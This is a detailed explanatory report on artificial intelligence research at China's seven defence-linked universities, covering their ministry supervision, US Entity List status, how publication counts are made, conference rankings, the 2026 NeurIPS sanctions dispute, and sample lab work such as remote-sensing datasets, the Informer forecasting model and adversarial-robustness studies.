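# Artificial intelligence research at China's Seven Sons of National Defence universities

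## The seven universities and how their AI papers are counted

The Seven Sons of National Defence (*guofang qizi*) are seven public universities that answer to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) rather than the Ministry of Education. They do research for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and for the companies that supply its weapons. They are not military academies, as most of their students are civilians and no student has to take up a military career. Their staff publish widely in open journals and at conferences, increasingly on artificial intelligence.

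Each university has an old speciality. Most of these are plain from the names or go back to the school's founding purpose.

| University | City | Founded | Traditional strength | On the US Entity List since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beihang University | Beijing | 1952 | Aircraft and spacecraft | 14 May 2001 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | Xi'an | 1938 | Aircraft, drones, underwater vehicles | 14 May 2001 |
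| Harbin Institute of Technology | Harbin | 1920 | Satellites, robotics | 5 June 2020 |
| Harbin Engineering University | Harbin | 1953 | Ships, submarines, nuclear power | 5 June 2020 |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | Beijing | 1940 | Armoured vehicles, munitions | 18 December 2020 |
| Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics | Nanjing | 1952 | Aircraft, especially helicopters | 18 December 2020 |
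| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Nanjing | 1953 | Guns, ammunition, explosives | 18 December 2020 |

The universities' specialities still show in some of their published work. In *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, Murphy (2024) sorted their English-language science and engineering papers by field and found that only Harbin Engineering publishes much on marine engineering and oceanography. The Chinese navy and three other bodies agreed in 2007 to support that university jointly. Otherwise, the seven publish in fairly similar fields. Electrical engineering and materials science lead at almost all of them, and each has several branches of computer science among its main fields.

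### Why they answer to an industry ministry

After 1949 the new People's Republic copied its university system from the Soviet Union, where ministries ran specialised colleges in their own fields. China's ministries of agriculture, health and finance all had their own universities. In 1961 seven technical schools came under the state commission for defence science, which Murphy calls COSTIND. Five of them are still in the group. The other two, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chengdu college that became the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, later left, and Harbin Engineering University and Nanjing University of Science and Technology took their places. Both of the schools that left now publish a great deal of AI research, which is not included in Seven Sons totals.

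In 1999 the State Council, China's cabinet, decided that most universities should stop reporting to any ministry except the Ministry of Education. The exceptions included the defence schools, China Foreign Affairs University, which stayed with the foreign ministry, and the University of Science and Technology of China, which stayed with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Ministry of Education supervises only 75 universities, so a different supervisor is not by itself a sign of military work. In 2008 the government created MIIT and gave it many of COSTIND's duties, including supervision of the seven universities. MIIT has a much broader remit than COSTIND had, because it regulates telecommunications, software and electronics manufacturing as well as overseeing the defence industry.

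Murphy identifies three parts to MIIT's control. The first is funding, since the seven universities are among the 70 "second-tier funding units" in the ministry's budget. Murphy assumes the sums are large but gives no figures.

MIIT also takes part in appointments, though its role varies with the post. At Beihang and Beijing Institute of Technology, it chose a vice president, but for the party secretary and the president, its officials only attended the meeting that announced the choice. This suggests that someone above the ministry fills the top two jobs.

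The rest is guidance, which looks like ordinary bureaucratic supervision in the universities' yearbooks. In January 2018, for example, an MIIT personnel official was present when Harbin Engineering's leaders gave their annual work reports.

The role of SASTIND, the state agency under MIIT that manages defence science and industry, is less clear. Several English-language studies have described it as the universities' direct supervisor. Murphy found one Chinese source that agreed, a web page of a research centre at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, but all the others named MIIT. The ministry also assigns SASTIND and the universities to different deputy ministers. Still, SASTIND is clearly involved. In 2016 it announced that over the following five years it would concentrate its support for higher education on the seven, which it called "military engineering universities", but it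 did not explain what the support consisted of. It is also unclear how the universities relate to the MIIT department that promotes military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and defence research and industry.

### The Entity List

All seven universities are on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence. The department added them in three rounds over almost twenty years.

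Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical were the first of the seven universities to be placed on the US Entity List. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Entity List* (2001) required exporters to get a licence to send Beihang anything that US export rules cover, but let them send Northwestern Polytechnical the least sensitive goods without one. Officials judged each application on whether the export would contribute materially to the spread of missiles. Northwestern Polytechnical lost its exemption on 20 September 2016, when another rule moved some encryption products into the least sensitive class. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2016) explains that the government did not want twelve listed Chinese organisations to obtain those products without a licence.

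The accusations of 2020 were more direct. In June, the Bureau of Industry and Security stated in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) that both Harbin universities had acquired or tried to acquire American goods for PLA programmes, and that Harbin Institute of Technology had sought US technology for missiles. In December, a second *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* rule (2020) made the same accusation about PLA programmes against Beijing Institute of Technology and the two Nanjing universities. It took effect on 18 December and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, four days later.

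For the five universities added in 2020, the licence requirement covers every item subject to US export rules, no licence exceptions apply, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. Beihang's terms have since been tightened to match. An unofficial copy of its entry from April 2026, Base's *Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (BUAA)*, shows the same presumption of denial.

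Nobody may export a covered item to these universities, re-export it from a third country or transfer it within China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) warns exporters that a breach can bring civil or criminal penalties. The export lawyer Kevin Wolf told The Wire China, a business news outlet, that the ban covers a toothbrush made in the United States as well as a server. It also covers software. In June 2020 the two Harbin universities lost access to products including MATLAB, a program widely used by engineers for numerical work, according to CCAS's *CHINA-US*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report.

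Companies in China can still legally sell the universities some Nvidia products, The Wire China explains, if the goods come from outside the United States, fall below certain performance thresholds and do not contain too many controlled parts. Listing restricts goods, software and technology but not authorship, so a scientist in the United States may still write a paper with a colleague at Beihang. Since a presidential directive of 1985, American policy has been to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. However, a proclamation of May 2020 suspended entry to the United States for many graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion, and the seven are probably among those institutions.

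### How CSET counts an AI paper

The universities publish openly, so their papers are the easiest evidence to get of what they do in AI. The most detailed count covers 2010 to 2020. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in a supplement to its 2021 study of AI research by China's security forces.

CSET starts with a merged corpus, a single database it built from several large indexes of scholarly work, including Web of Science, Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph and China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese-language journals. It then searches each paper's title, abstract or full text for terms from a hand-compiled list of AI keywords in Chinese and English, and counts any paper with at least one match. The list includes terms from before the rise of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks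 that now dominates the field.

CSET then assigns each paper to universities by searching the authors' affiliations for the seven universities' names and their variants in Chinese and English. For Beihang, these include the full Chinese name, "Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics", "BUAA" and the two-character short form 北航. A paper counts once for a university if at least one author lists it as an affiliation, regardless of how many others do.

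Finally, CSET counts papers from CNKI separately from the rest of the merged corpus, which is mostly in English. In 2018, about half of the universities' AI papers were still in CNKI and would be missing from an English-only count. Murphy's figures are based on Web of Science and include no Chinese-language papers.

Elsewhere, CSET has grouped papers into clusters of related research and treated every paper in a sufficiently AI-heavy cluster as AI. It has also used a classifier, a model that learns from examples to predict whether a paper is relevant to AI. A classifier can judge a paper by more than the presence of a single word, but CSET's worked only on English and had to be paired with a keyword search for Chinese. Comparisons between the two languages would then reflect two different tests, so CSET chose keywords for both, even though they are a cruder test.

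CSRankings, a public ranking of computer science departments, works on quite another principle. It ignores most of the literature and counts only papers at a short list of selective conferences, and only those by faculty members on its rolls. A paper with N authors gives each of those faculty members 1/N of a credit. The site adds up these author-adjusted counts for each area of computer science and then combines the areas with a geometric mean. For a department with adjusted counts a₁ to aₙ in n areas, the score is

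((a₁ + 1) × (a₂ + 1) × … × (aₙ + 1))^(1/n)

The added 1 keeps a single empty area from reducing the whole score to zero. The formula rewards breadth. A department with 8 credits in computer vision and none in language processing scores √(9 × 1) = 3, while one with 3 credits in each scores √(4 × 4) = 4, despite its smaller total. A university that is strong mainly in one area, as an aerospace school might be in image analysis, can therefore rank lower than it would by total output.

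### One paper, several totals

Suppose a paper has two authors from Beihang, one from Harbin Institute of Technology and one from a PLA university. Full counting, which CSET uses, credits each of the three institutions with a whole paper. Fractional counting divides a single credit among either the authors or their institutions.

| Method | Beihang | Harbin Institute of Technology | PLA university | Seven Sons together |
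|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 as a group, 2 as a sum of universities |
| Fractional, by author | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Fractional, by institution | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Under full counting the one paper yields three credits, so adding up the totals for different institutions counts some papers more than once. The group's total depends on whether the counter treats the Seven Sons as one organisation or adds seven separate figures. Full counts also rise when researchers collaborate more, even if they write no more papers. CSRankings might give an even smaller number. If one of the Beihang authors is a professor listed in CSRankings and the other three people are students, Beihang gets 1/4 and the other institutions get nothing.

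Fractional counting is better for comparing how much work institutions produce. Full counting is more useful for tracing ties between universities and the armed forces, because a paper with one PLA author in four is evidence of a working relationship, which a credit of 1/4 would obscure.

### Where the counts go wrong

CSET's search includes applications of AI as well as research on AI itself. A paper that uses an off-the-shelf neural network to detect faults in a jet engine counts as much as one that introduces a new learning algorithm. Because so much of the Seven Sons' work is applied, this probably inflates their figures more than those of a university with a strong computer science department and little engineering.

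Secret research has the opposite effect and lowers the counts. Murphy notes that more than 150 Chinese universities hold credentials for confidential research on weapons, and some of that research is never published. A low count can therefore be misleading, as CSET's figures for the PLA show. Analysts regard two PLA branches, the Strategic Support Force and the Equipment Development Department, as main drivers of military AI, yet CSET found no AI papers from either branch in eleven years of publications outside CNKI. CSET suggests that their staff may publish under other affiliations or that the work is classified.

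Counting papers by university name can miss some papers and wrongly include others. Beihang's entry on the Entity List includes ten branch institutes, from Qingdao to Shenzhen, and Harbin Institute of Technology has campuses in Shenzhen and Weihai. CSET's search finds a branch's papers as long as its authors write the parent university's name, but a ranking that lists the Shenzhen campus as a separate institution leaves those papers out of Harbin's count. Short names can match unrelated organizations. One of CSET's search terms for Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics is 南航, which is also the everyday name of China Southern Airlines. Because written Chinese has no spaces between words, a plain search for 南航 would also match Hainan Airlines (海南航空). CSET does not report how many false matches it had. There are probably few, because authors usually give their employer's full name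 and airlines publish little on AI.

These counts do not measure the quality of papers, although CSRankings includes only selective conferences. Citations are the usual way to judge quality, but colleagues in China have told Murphy that researchers there trade them, which would make the work look more influential than it is. Murphy presents this as anecdote and has no estimate of how common it is. Author lists also do not show who led a joint project and who supplied the labour or equipment.

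## How much they publish and how they rank at the main conferences

From 2010 to 2020, the seven universities together published more AI research than any of the other groups in CSET's supplement: the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police; two branches of the PLA; and the 37 universities that belong to the armed forces. This is not very surprising, since the seven are large engineering universities, while the 37 include flight academies, medical universities and schools for non-commissioned officers.

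The seven universities already published many AI papers in 2010, and over the decade their output shifted towards English. In 2018 they had 3,781 AI papers in CNKI, a Chinese research database, and 3,802 outside it, most of them in English. That was the first year in which the papers outside CNKI outnumbered those in it.

CSET gives these totals only for the group as a whole. The seven averaged about 540 AI papers each in CNKI in 2018, while Tsinghua University, one of China's strongest research universities, had more than 1,600 in 2020. The years differ, and one of the seven may have published far more than the average. Still, the group's total is probably large more because it combines seven universities than because any one of them publishes as much as Tsinghua.

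AI research made up 16% of what the seven universities published in 2020. The share was rising but was lower than at the other organizations CSET examined.

| Body | AI share of publications, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | 32% |
| PLA Strategic Support Force and Equipment Development Department | About 24% (CNKI papers only) |
| PLA universities | 19% |
| Seven Sons | 16% |

A low share of AI papers is unsurprising for universities that also publish heavily on materials and electrical engineering. The police ministry has narrower interests, including surveillance, which relies on AI to interpret video.

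CSET points out that AI publishing by China's security-related bodies began rising in about 2017, the year the State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. AI research was also growing in many other countries then, so some of the rise would probably have happened without the plan.

### Chinese and English

The security forces publish AI research almost entirely in Chinese. In *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces*, Murdick, Chou and colleagues (2021) counted papers by the PLA, the police ministry and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that deals with riots and terrorism. Of their AI papers from 2010 to 2019, 93% (51,602) were only in the Chinese database CNKI and 3,734 appeared elsewhere. The Chinese-language share for papers on all subjects was 83%. AI was one of the few areas of growth. Between 2017 and 2019, the forces' total output fell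 by about 3% a year, while their AI papers increased by 18% a year.

That 93% covers ten years, while the seven universities' even split is for 2018 alone, so comparing them slightly exaggerates the difference. Most of the universities' papers were in Chinese until then, so CNKI's share of their output over the decade was probably above half. Even so, the gap is large, and CSET saw no similar change of language at the security forces.

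The most likely reason is that the two groups write for different readers. International papers help academics at the seven universities advance their careers, while a PLA engineer writes mainly for colleagues in the PLA. Neither CSET study tests this explanation, but the 2026 dispute over NeurIPS, one of the leading annual conferences on machine learning, gives it some indirect support. A national scientific body punished the conference by refusing to count its papers in assessments, which would have had little effect if such papers had not counted before.

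The security forces' preference for Chinese is weak evidence of concealment. Foreign analysts can use CNKI, and CSET gets its copy through an American distributor. The forces' Chinese and English papers also cover much the same subjects. Murdick and colleagues grouped papers that tend to cite one another into clusters, and found Chinese-language papers by the security forces in 1,690 AI clusters. The forces had also published in English in all but one of those clusters.

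A university's English-language papers are not necessarily civilian. A method for tracking vehicles from the air has the same uses whether the paper is in English or Chinese. Some papers belong to both groups because the universities and the PLA wrote them together.

Secret work is missing from both sets of figures. Murdick and colleagues think researchers probably avoid discussing specific applications of AI in public, and they take the small number of papers from the People's Armed Police as a sign that more of its research is secret. A university laboratory could also publish its general work on image recognition but withhold a report on how a missile uses it.

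### At the main conferences

CSET's figures stop in 2020, and Chinese computer science has grown a great deal since then. Scott Delman of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body and publisher, told The Wire China that 40% of the 40,000 articles the association published in 2025 had a corresponding author in China, double the 2020 level.

The more recent paper counts by institution come from conferences, which in AI carry as much prestige as journals. NeurIPS and ICLR cover machine learning, CVPR covers computer vision (the automated analysis of images and video) and ICRA covers robotics. None of the seven universities is among the leading institutions named in the available rankings for CVPR 2025, NeurIPS 2025 or ICLR 2026.

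Paper Copilot's *CVPR 2025 Venue Overview* and *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* each list the eight most frequent affiliations. The site does not state its counting rule, but it must be counting authors rather than papers, because it lists 12,046 entries for China at NeurIPS, which accepted 5,275 papers. Tsinghua has 859 entries on the NeurIPS list. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, a WIRED article, reports that Tsinghua was on 390 NeurIPS papers, or just over two Tsinghua authors per paper. Paper Copilot's lists therefore favour universities that contribute whole teams over those that contribute single co-authors.

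Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist at Seattle Children's Hospital, found 332 ICLR 2026 papers with a Tsinghua author, according to the South China Morning Post's *Basically a Chinese racket* (2026). Data Party THU's blog post *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers* gives a count of 331, along with totals for four more institutions.

There is less evidence on robotics. PulseAugur's *ICRA 2026*, an automated news summary, ranks Tsinghua first with 74 papers and places 11 Chinese institutions in the top 20, but does not name the other ten. Harbin Institute of Technology, which has long specialised in robotics, is a reasonable guess for one of them.

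| Conference | Source | What it counts | Tsinghua | Zhejiang | Lowest place listed | Each of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2025 | Paper Copilot | Authors | 359 (3rd) | 383 (2nd) | 8th: Tencent, 196 | Outside top 8 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Paper Copilot | Authors | 859 (1st) | 456 (7th) | 8th: Chinese University of Hong Kong, 439 | Outside top 8 |
| ICLR 2026 | Data Party THU | Papers, full counting | 331 (1st) | 220 (4th) | 5th: Chinese Academy of Sciences, 206 | Outside top 5 |
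| ICLR 2026 | South China Morning Post | Papers, first author only | 174 (1st) | 2nd, no figure | 4th: Peking University, no figure | Outside top 4 |
| ICRA 2026 | PulseAugur | Papers, rule not stated | 74 (1st) | No figure | None | No figure |
| CVPR 2026 | None | None | No figure | No figure | None | No figure |
| NeurIPS 2026 | None | None | No figure | No figure | None | No figure |

The gaps for 2026 matter because the conferences are still growing. CVPR (2026) received 16,092 submissions, 24% more than the year before. It accepted 4,090, or about 25%, according to the website *CVPR 2026 · Paper Explorer* (2026). The website also ranks institutions, but its rankings are labelled exploratory because authors write their affiliations in many ways. ICRA accepted a larger share, 1,882 of 4,947 submissions (38%), according to *2026 IEEE ICRA · International Conference on Robotics and Automation*.

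We have not checked how the universities rank at the robotics conference IROS, in CSRankings by area, in the Nature Index (which counts papers in selected science journals), or in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's technology tracker (which ranks institutions by their highly cited papers). An engineering school might do better in some of these than at NeurIPS.

The lists give an upper limit for each university's total, though not an exact figure. At CVPR 2025, none of the seven should have had more than 196 author entries, about half of Zhejiang's total. At NeurIPS 2025, the limit was 439, about half of Tsinghua's. The real totals could be far below these limits, or slightly above them if Paper Copilot lists branch campuses separately.

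The seven universities could have a large combined total even if each ranks modestly. If each had 190 entries at CVPR 2025, none would be in the top eight, but together they would have 1,330, more than three times the 412 of Peking University, which came first. There is room for such a total, since the five mainland universities on Paper Copilot's CVPR list account for only about a fifth of China's 8,192 entries.

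Lopushanskyy's analysis of ICLR also shows how much the results depend on the counting rule. Tsinghua's total drops from 332 papers to 174 when only the first author's institution gets credit, so its researchers led about half of the papers they worked on. By full counting, mainland China had about 44% of the total among the top 50 institutions and the United States about 32%. By fractional counting, China had 28.1% and the United States 28.3%.

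None of these sources gives a first-author count. One would be especially useful for the seven, because it would show which universities lead projects and which mostly join projects led by others.

A university's rank could change between NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026 solely because AI World, a project that tracks the global AI industry, changed how it identified authors' affiliations. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), which mapped NeurIPS 2025 for AI World, took affiliations from authors' registrations on OpenReview, the website where the conference handles its reviews. For ICLR 2026, AI World used the affiliations printed on the papers. Someone who wrote a paper at Beihang and then moved to a company might count for the company under the first method and for Beihang under the second.

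### Citations, talks and awards

The totals do not show whether other researchers use the work, and CSET's supplement has no citation counts for the seven universities. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index ranks China ahead of the United States in papers, patents and citations, according to the South China Morning Post, but those figures cover the whole country.

Conferences also judge quality when they choose which papers to present as talks, since most accepted papers appear only as posters. At ICLR 2026, about 4% of accepted papers were given talks, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026). Chinese institutions accounted for about 40% of author affiliations on the posters but only 30% on the talks, while American institutions had a larger share of the talks than of the posters.

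Tsinghua is an exception to that national pattern. It had 19 oral presentations, more than any other institution in the world, and they made up nearly 6% of its papers. There is no count of orals for the seven universities, so whether their share is closer to Tsinghua's or to the national average is unknown.

None of the seven led a top prize-winning paper at NeurIPS 2025 or ICLR 2026. Researchers at Qwen (the AI model team of the Chinese company Alibaba), Princeton and the University of Washington led the three papers that won best-paper awards at NeurIPS. The three papers that ICLR honoured came from Microsoft and Salesforce, from New York University and the Flatiron Institute, and from a group of European institutions. But prizes are too rare to reveal much about one university, and even Tsinghua, which had the most papers at both conferences, did not lead any of these six.

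### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

For a few days in 2026 it looked as if NeurIPS would exclude the seven universities. On 23 March the US foundation that runs the conference published that year's handbook for authors. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), this was the first time NeurIPS had explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions. The foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations, and linked to a US government database of restricted organisations.

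That database included the Entity List, and therefore all seven universities. An AFP report carried by The Star, *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), listed Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang among the institutions under US sanctions. The Wire China interpreted the ban as also covering the listed institutions' collaborators. On that reading, an author elsewhere could have had a paper excluded because of one co-author at Beihang. The Entity List's own restrictions are much narrower.

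Within days, the China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged their members not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do academic work for it. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee its reviews. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, condemned NeurIPS for politicising academic affairs (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*).

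CAST also stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS and said it would spend the money on domestic conferences, or on international ones that respected Chinese academics' rights. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* adds that CAST would no longer count NeurIPS papers as qualifying work for its funding programmes, although it would still recognise their academic impact if a Chinese academic society had assessed them.

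NeurIPS backed down four days after the handbook came out. It apologised and blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its legal team, explaining that the database covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow (NeurIPS, 2026). The corrected rule applies only to the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which The Wire China describes as aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, so being on the Entity List was no longer an obstacle. NeurIPS said this matched its own past practice and that of other conferences. In 2019 the engineering publisher IEEE had also backed down over restrictions on researchers from Huawei after similar protests in China.

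CAST did not change its position after the apology. In the weeks before the May submission deadline, one researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that deciding whether to submit was still difficult. Another scientist, who had previously helped to run NeurIPS reviews, said many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that a NeurIPS paper would now look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Meanwhile, CAST and other national bodies had begun asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their events more competitive.

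The seven may have submitted fewer papers as a result, but there is no count of their submissions or acceptances for NeurIPS 2026, which opens in Sydney on 6 December. The accounts in The Wire China come from a handful of people, none of whom it identifies as being at one of the seven. A drop in Beihang's papers would be hard to interpret on its own, because CAST's policy also applied to scholars at unlisted universities. A much larger drop at the seven than at Tsinghua or Zhejiang would be better evidence that the brief ban on listed institutions had deterred the seven's researchers.

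## What their laboratories work on

Much of the universities' best-known AI research deals with problems that civilian engineers also face, such as finding objects in aerial photographs or forecasting electricity demand. Their robotics research more clearly reflects their long-standing work on aircraft, ships and submarines.

### Overhead images

Researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical's School of Automation helped create two widely used collections of satellite and aerial images. The images come from Google Earth, and both collections are free for other researchers to use.

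In *Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification*, Cheng, Han and Lu (2017) introduced the image collection NWPU-RESISC45 because existing collections had become too small and too easy. The most popular one had only 2,100 images, and the best programs already classified almost all of them correctly. Each image in NWPU-RESISC45 has a single label for the whole scene, such as "airport", "wetland" or "palace", so a program trained on the collection learns to sort images by type but not to locate a ship within an image.

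*Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2019) introduced DIOR, an image collection for object detection. People drew a box around each object by hand and labelled it with one of 20 classes. Cheng and Han also worked on DIOR, with co-authors who included researchers at the Zhengzhou Institute of Surveying and Mapping.

| | NWPU-RESISC45 | DIOR |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 31,500 | 23,463 |
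| Image size in pixels | 256 × 256 | 800 × 800 |
| Ground covered by one pixel | Mostly 0.2 to 30 metres | 0.5 to 30 metres |
| Classes | 45 types of scene, 700 images each | 20 types of object |
| Labels | One per image | About 190,000 boxes |
| Places shown | Over 100 countries and regions | Over 80 countries |
| Best score at release | 90.4% of images classified correctly | 66.1% mean average precision |

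To train a detector on DIOR, a researcher feeds it images from the training set, and it outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. The training program measures how far these are from the hand-drawn boxes and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Li and colleagues set aside 5,862 images for training, 5,863 for checking progress and choosing settings, and 11,738 for the final test.

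In the test, a detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the real one by more than 50%. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a ship's box is 40 pixels square. If the detector places a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 1,200/2,000, or 60%, and the detection is correct. If the box is 20 pixels off, the overlap falls to 33% and the detection counts as a false alarm.

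The score must also penalise false alarms and missed objects. For each class, the researcher ranks the detections by confidence and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision summarises how high precision stays as recall rises, and the final score is the mean of average precision over all 20 classes.

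Li and colleagues tested 12 detectors, and the best two tied at 66.1%. Scores varied widely by class. One detector scored 87.4% on ships, but none scored above 49% on vehicles or bridges. The researchers attribute the low scores to poor image quality and cluttered backgrounds. Size must matter too, because a car four metres long spans only eight pixels even in DIOR's sharpest images.

Other researchers still use both collections. *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks* (2025) used NWPU-RESISC45 to test a way of training on unreliable labels from several sources, partly because the collection is a common benchmark. *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025) included DIOR among its six test sets for finding objects in overhead images, and listed urban planning and disaster monitoring as uses for the task.

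Nanjing University of Science and Technology also has a long-established pattern-recognition group. Its work has ranged from face recognition to general methods for detecting objects in photographs.

### Beihang's Informer

Informer is a model for long forecasts, such as the hourly temperature of an electrical transformer over the next 20 days. Four of the paper's seven authors were at Beihang, and the others were at the University of California, Berkeley, Rutgers University and a Beijing company. Zhou and colleagues list the Beihang units as the School of Computer Science and Engineering (SCSE) and a centre for big data and brain computing (BDBC). The paper won a best-paper award in 2021 at AAAI, a general AI conference, according to *Informer*, the University of Pavia's online guide to the method.

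Informer is a version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Transformers use an operation called attention to measure how relevant the parts of a sequence are to one another. Attention gives each time step a query and a key, both lists of numbers, and multiplies every query by every key. The products determine how much weight each time step receives. A sequence of L time steps needs L² products, so doubling its length quadruples the computation.

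Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informer*, noticed that a small share of these products accounts for most of the attention. For many queries the weights are almost equal, and the result is close to a plain average of the whole sequence. There is little point in calculating it exactly. Informer looks for the queries whose weights are uneven, using the score

M(qᵢ) = maxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) − meanⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d)

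where qᵢ is the query, the kⱼ are the keys and d is how many numbers each contains. A high score means that at least one key stands out from the rest.

Calculating this score exactly for every query would take all L² products, which Informer is designed to avoid. It instead estimates the scores from a random sample of about L ln L products, where ln is the natural logarithm. It then keeps only the c ln L queries with the highest scores and multiplies each of them by all L keys. Zhou and colleagues set c to 5. The other queries get the plain average.

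For a sequence of 1,000 steps, ln L is about 6.9. Informer samples roughly 6,900 products, keeps 35 queries and calculates 35,000 more products for them. The total is about 42,000, compared with a million for ordinary attention. The saving increases with the length of the sequence:

| Steps | Ordinary attention | Queries kept | Informer, including the sample | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 23 | 2,800 | 4 times |
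| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 35 | 42,000 | 24 times |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 46 | 552,000 | 181 times |

The model's computation grows in proportion to L log L instead of L², where L is the length of the sequence. The model also halves the sequence's length between attention layers, which saves memory. It produces the whole forecast at once, which is faster than predicting one step at a time and keeps early mistakes from carrying over into later predictions.

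Tests of Informer used the temperatures of electrical transformers in two Chinese counties, the electricity use of 321 customers and weather records from nearly 1,600 places in the United States. For forecasts of a single quantity 720 steps ahead, its squared error was about 60% lower than that of an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step. Informer skips most of the products that ordinary attention computes, which made it slightly less accurate in some tests. On one set of transformer temperatures, a version with ordinary attention had an error of 0.257 at 720 hours, against 0.269 for Informer. But ordinary attention ran out of memory when the input reached 1,440 hours, while Informer could still handle 2,880.

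### Language models at Harbin Institute of Technology

Language researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology work on hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible statements that are false or unsupported. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) reviews research on the causes, detection and prevention of hallucination. Eight of the paper's eleven authors were at Harbin, seven of them with email addresses at the university's information retrieval group, and the other three were at Huawei.

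Older language programs each did a single task, such as summarising or translating, and researchers mostly checked whether the output matched a source text. People ask a chatbot about anything, often without giving it a source, so Huang and colleagues separate factual errors from failures to be faithful to the conversation. Their examples of factual errors include a model crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone and inventing a "Parisian tiger" driven to extinction by the Eiffel Tower.

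An unfaithful answer can be factually correct. If a user asks a model to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and it replies that the capital is Paris, it has ignored the instruction. A model can also contradict a document the user supplied, or its own reasoning, as in the survey's example of a model that correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

Huang and colleagues trace hallucinations to the training data, the training process and how a model generates answers. Part of the problem is that a model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which is a different goal from answering questions truthfully. Later training on human instructions and preferences narrows the gap. Developers can also have a model look up documents before it answers, but Huang and colleagues warn that such systems still hallucinate.

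### AI safety research at Beihang

Researchers at Beihang have published many papers on adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that cause an AI system to make a mistake. For example, a change to a photograph that a person would hardly notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Research on resisting these attacks is part of AI safety, but a narrower part than research on keeping very capable AI systems under human control.

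The standard defence is adversarial training. During training, a program searches for the small change to each image that does the most damage, and the network then learns to classify the altered image correctly. In symbols, the aim is to find the network settings θ that minimise the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y)

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f the network and δ the change, which may be no larger than ε.

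*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), co-written by Xingxing Wei and students at Beihang's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, addresses the problem that a network may resist attacks better for some classes of object than for others. For example, a network under attack might still recognise 80% of cars but only 20% of cats. With equal numbers of each, its average would be 50%, which hides the weakness, and an attacker could concentrate on cats. The paper's method uses distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. These outputs are "soft" labels, such as 70% cat and 30% dog, which carry more information than the single word "cat". The method adjusts the soft labels to counter the bias against the classes that are hardest to protect.

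Researchers also test attacks on physical objects and working systems. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) cites attacks on lane detection, vehicle detection and the X-ray software that looks for prohibited items in luggage. Publishing an attack lets engineers fix the weakness, but it also reveals it to anyone who wants to exploit it. Defences against these attacks are also dual-use, since a detector that is hard to fool would be useful in a driverless car or a weapon.

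### Robots, drones and underwater vehicles

Beijing Institute of Technology has built humanoid robots since the early 2000s. Much of its published work on them concerns walking and balance. A two-legged robot has a small area of support and must keep adjusting its steps to stay upright, so researchers also study how it can fall with less damage and get up again.

Researchers at Harbin Engineering University work on underwater vehicles that operate without a pilot. Seawater absorbs radio signals, so these vehicles cannot use satellite navigation below the surface and have to estimate their position from their own movements. Small errors build up unless the vehicle corrects them, for example with sonar. The university's papers deal with this problem and with keeping a vehicle on course in currents.

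Drones are a major subject at Northwestern Polytechnical University and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Published research covers stable flight, route planning and flying several drones together without collisions. Many papers in this field, from these universities and elsewhere, report simulations or short trials, which are a poor guide to performance in bad weather or with unreliable communications.

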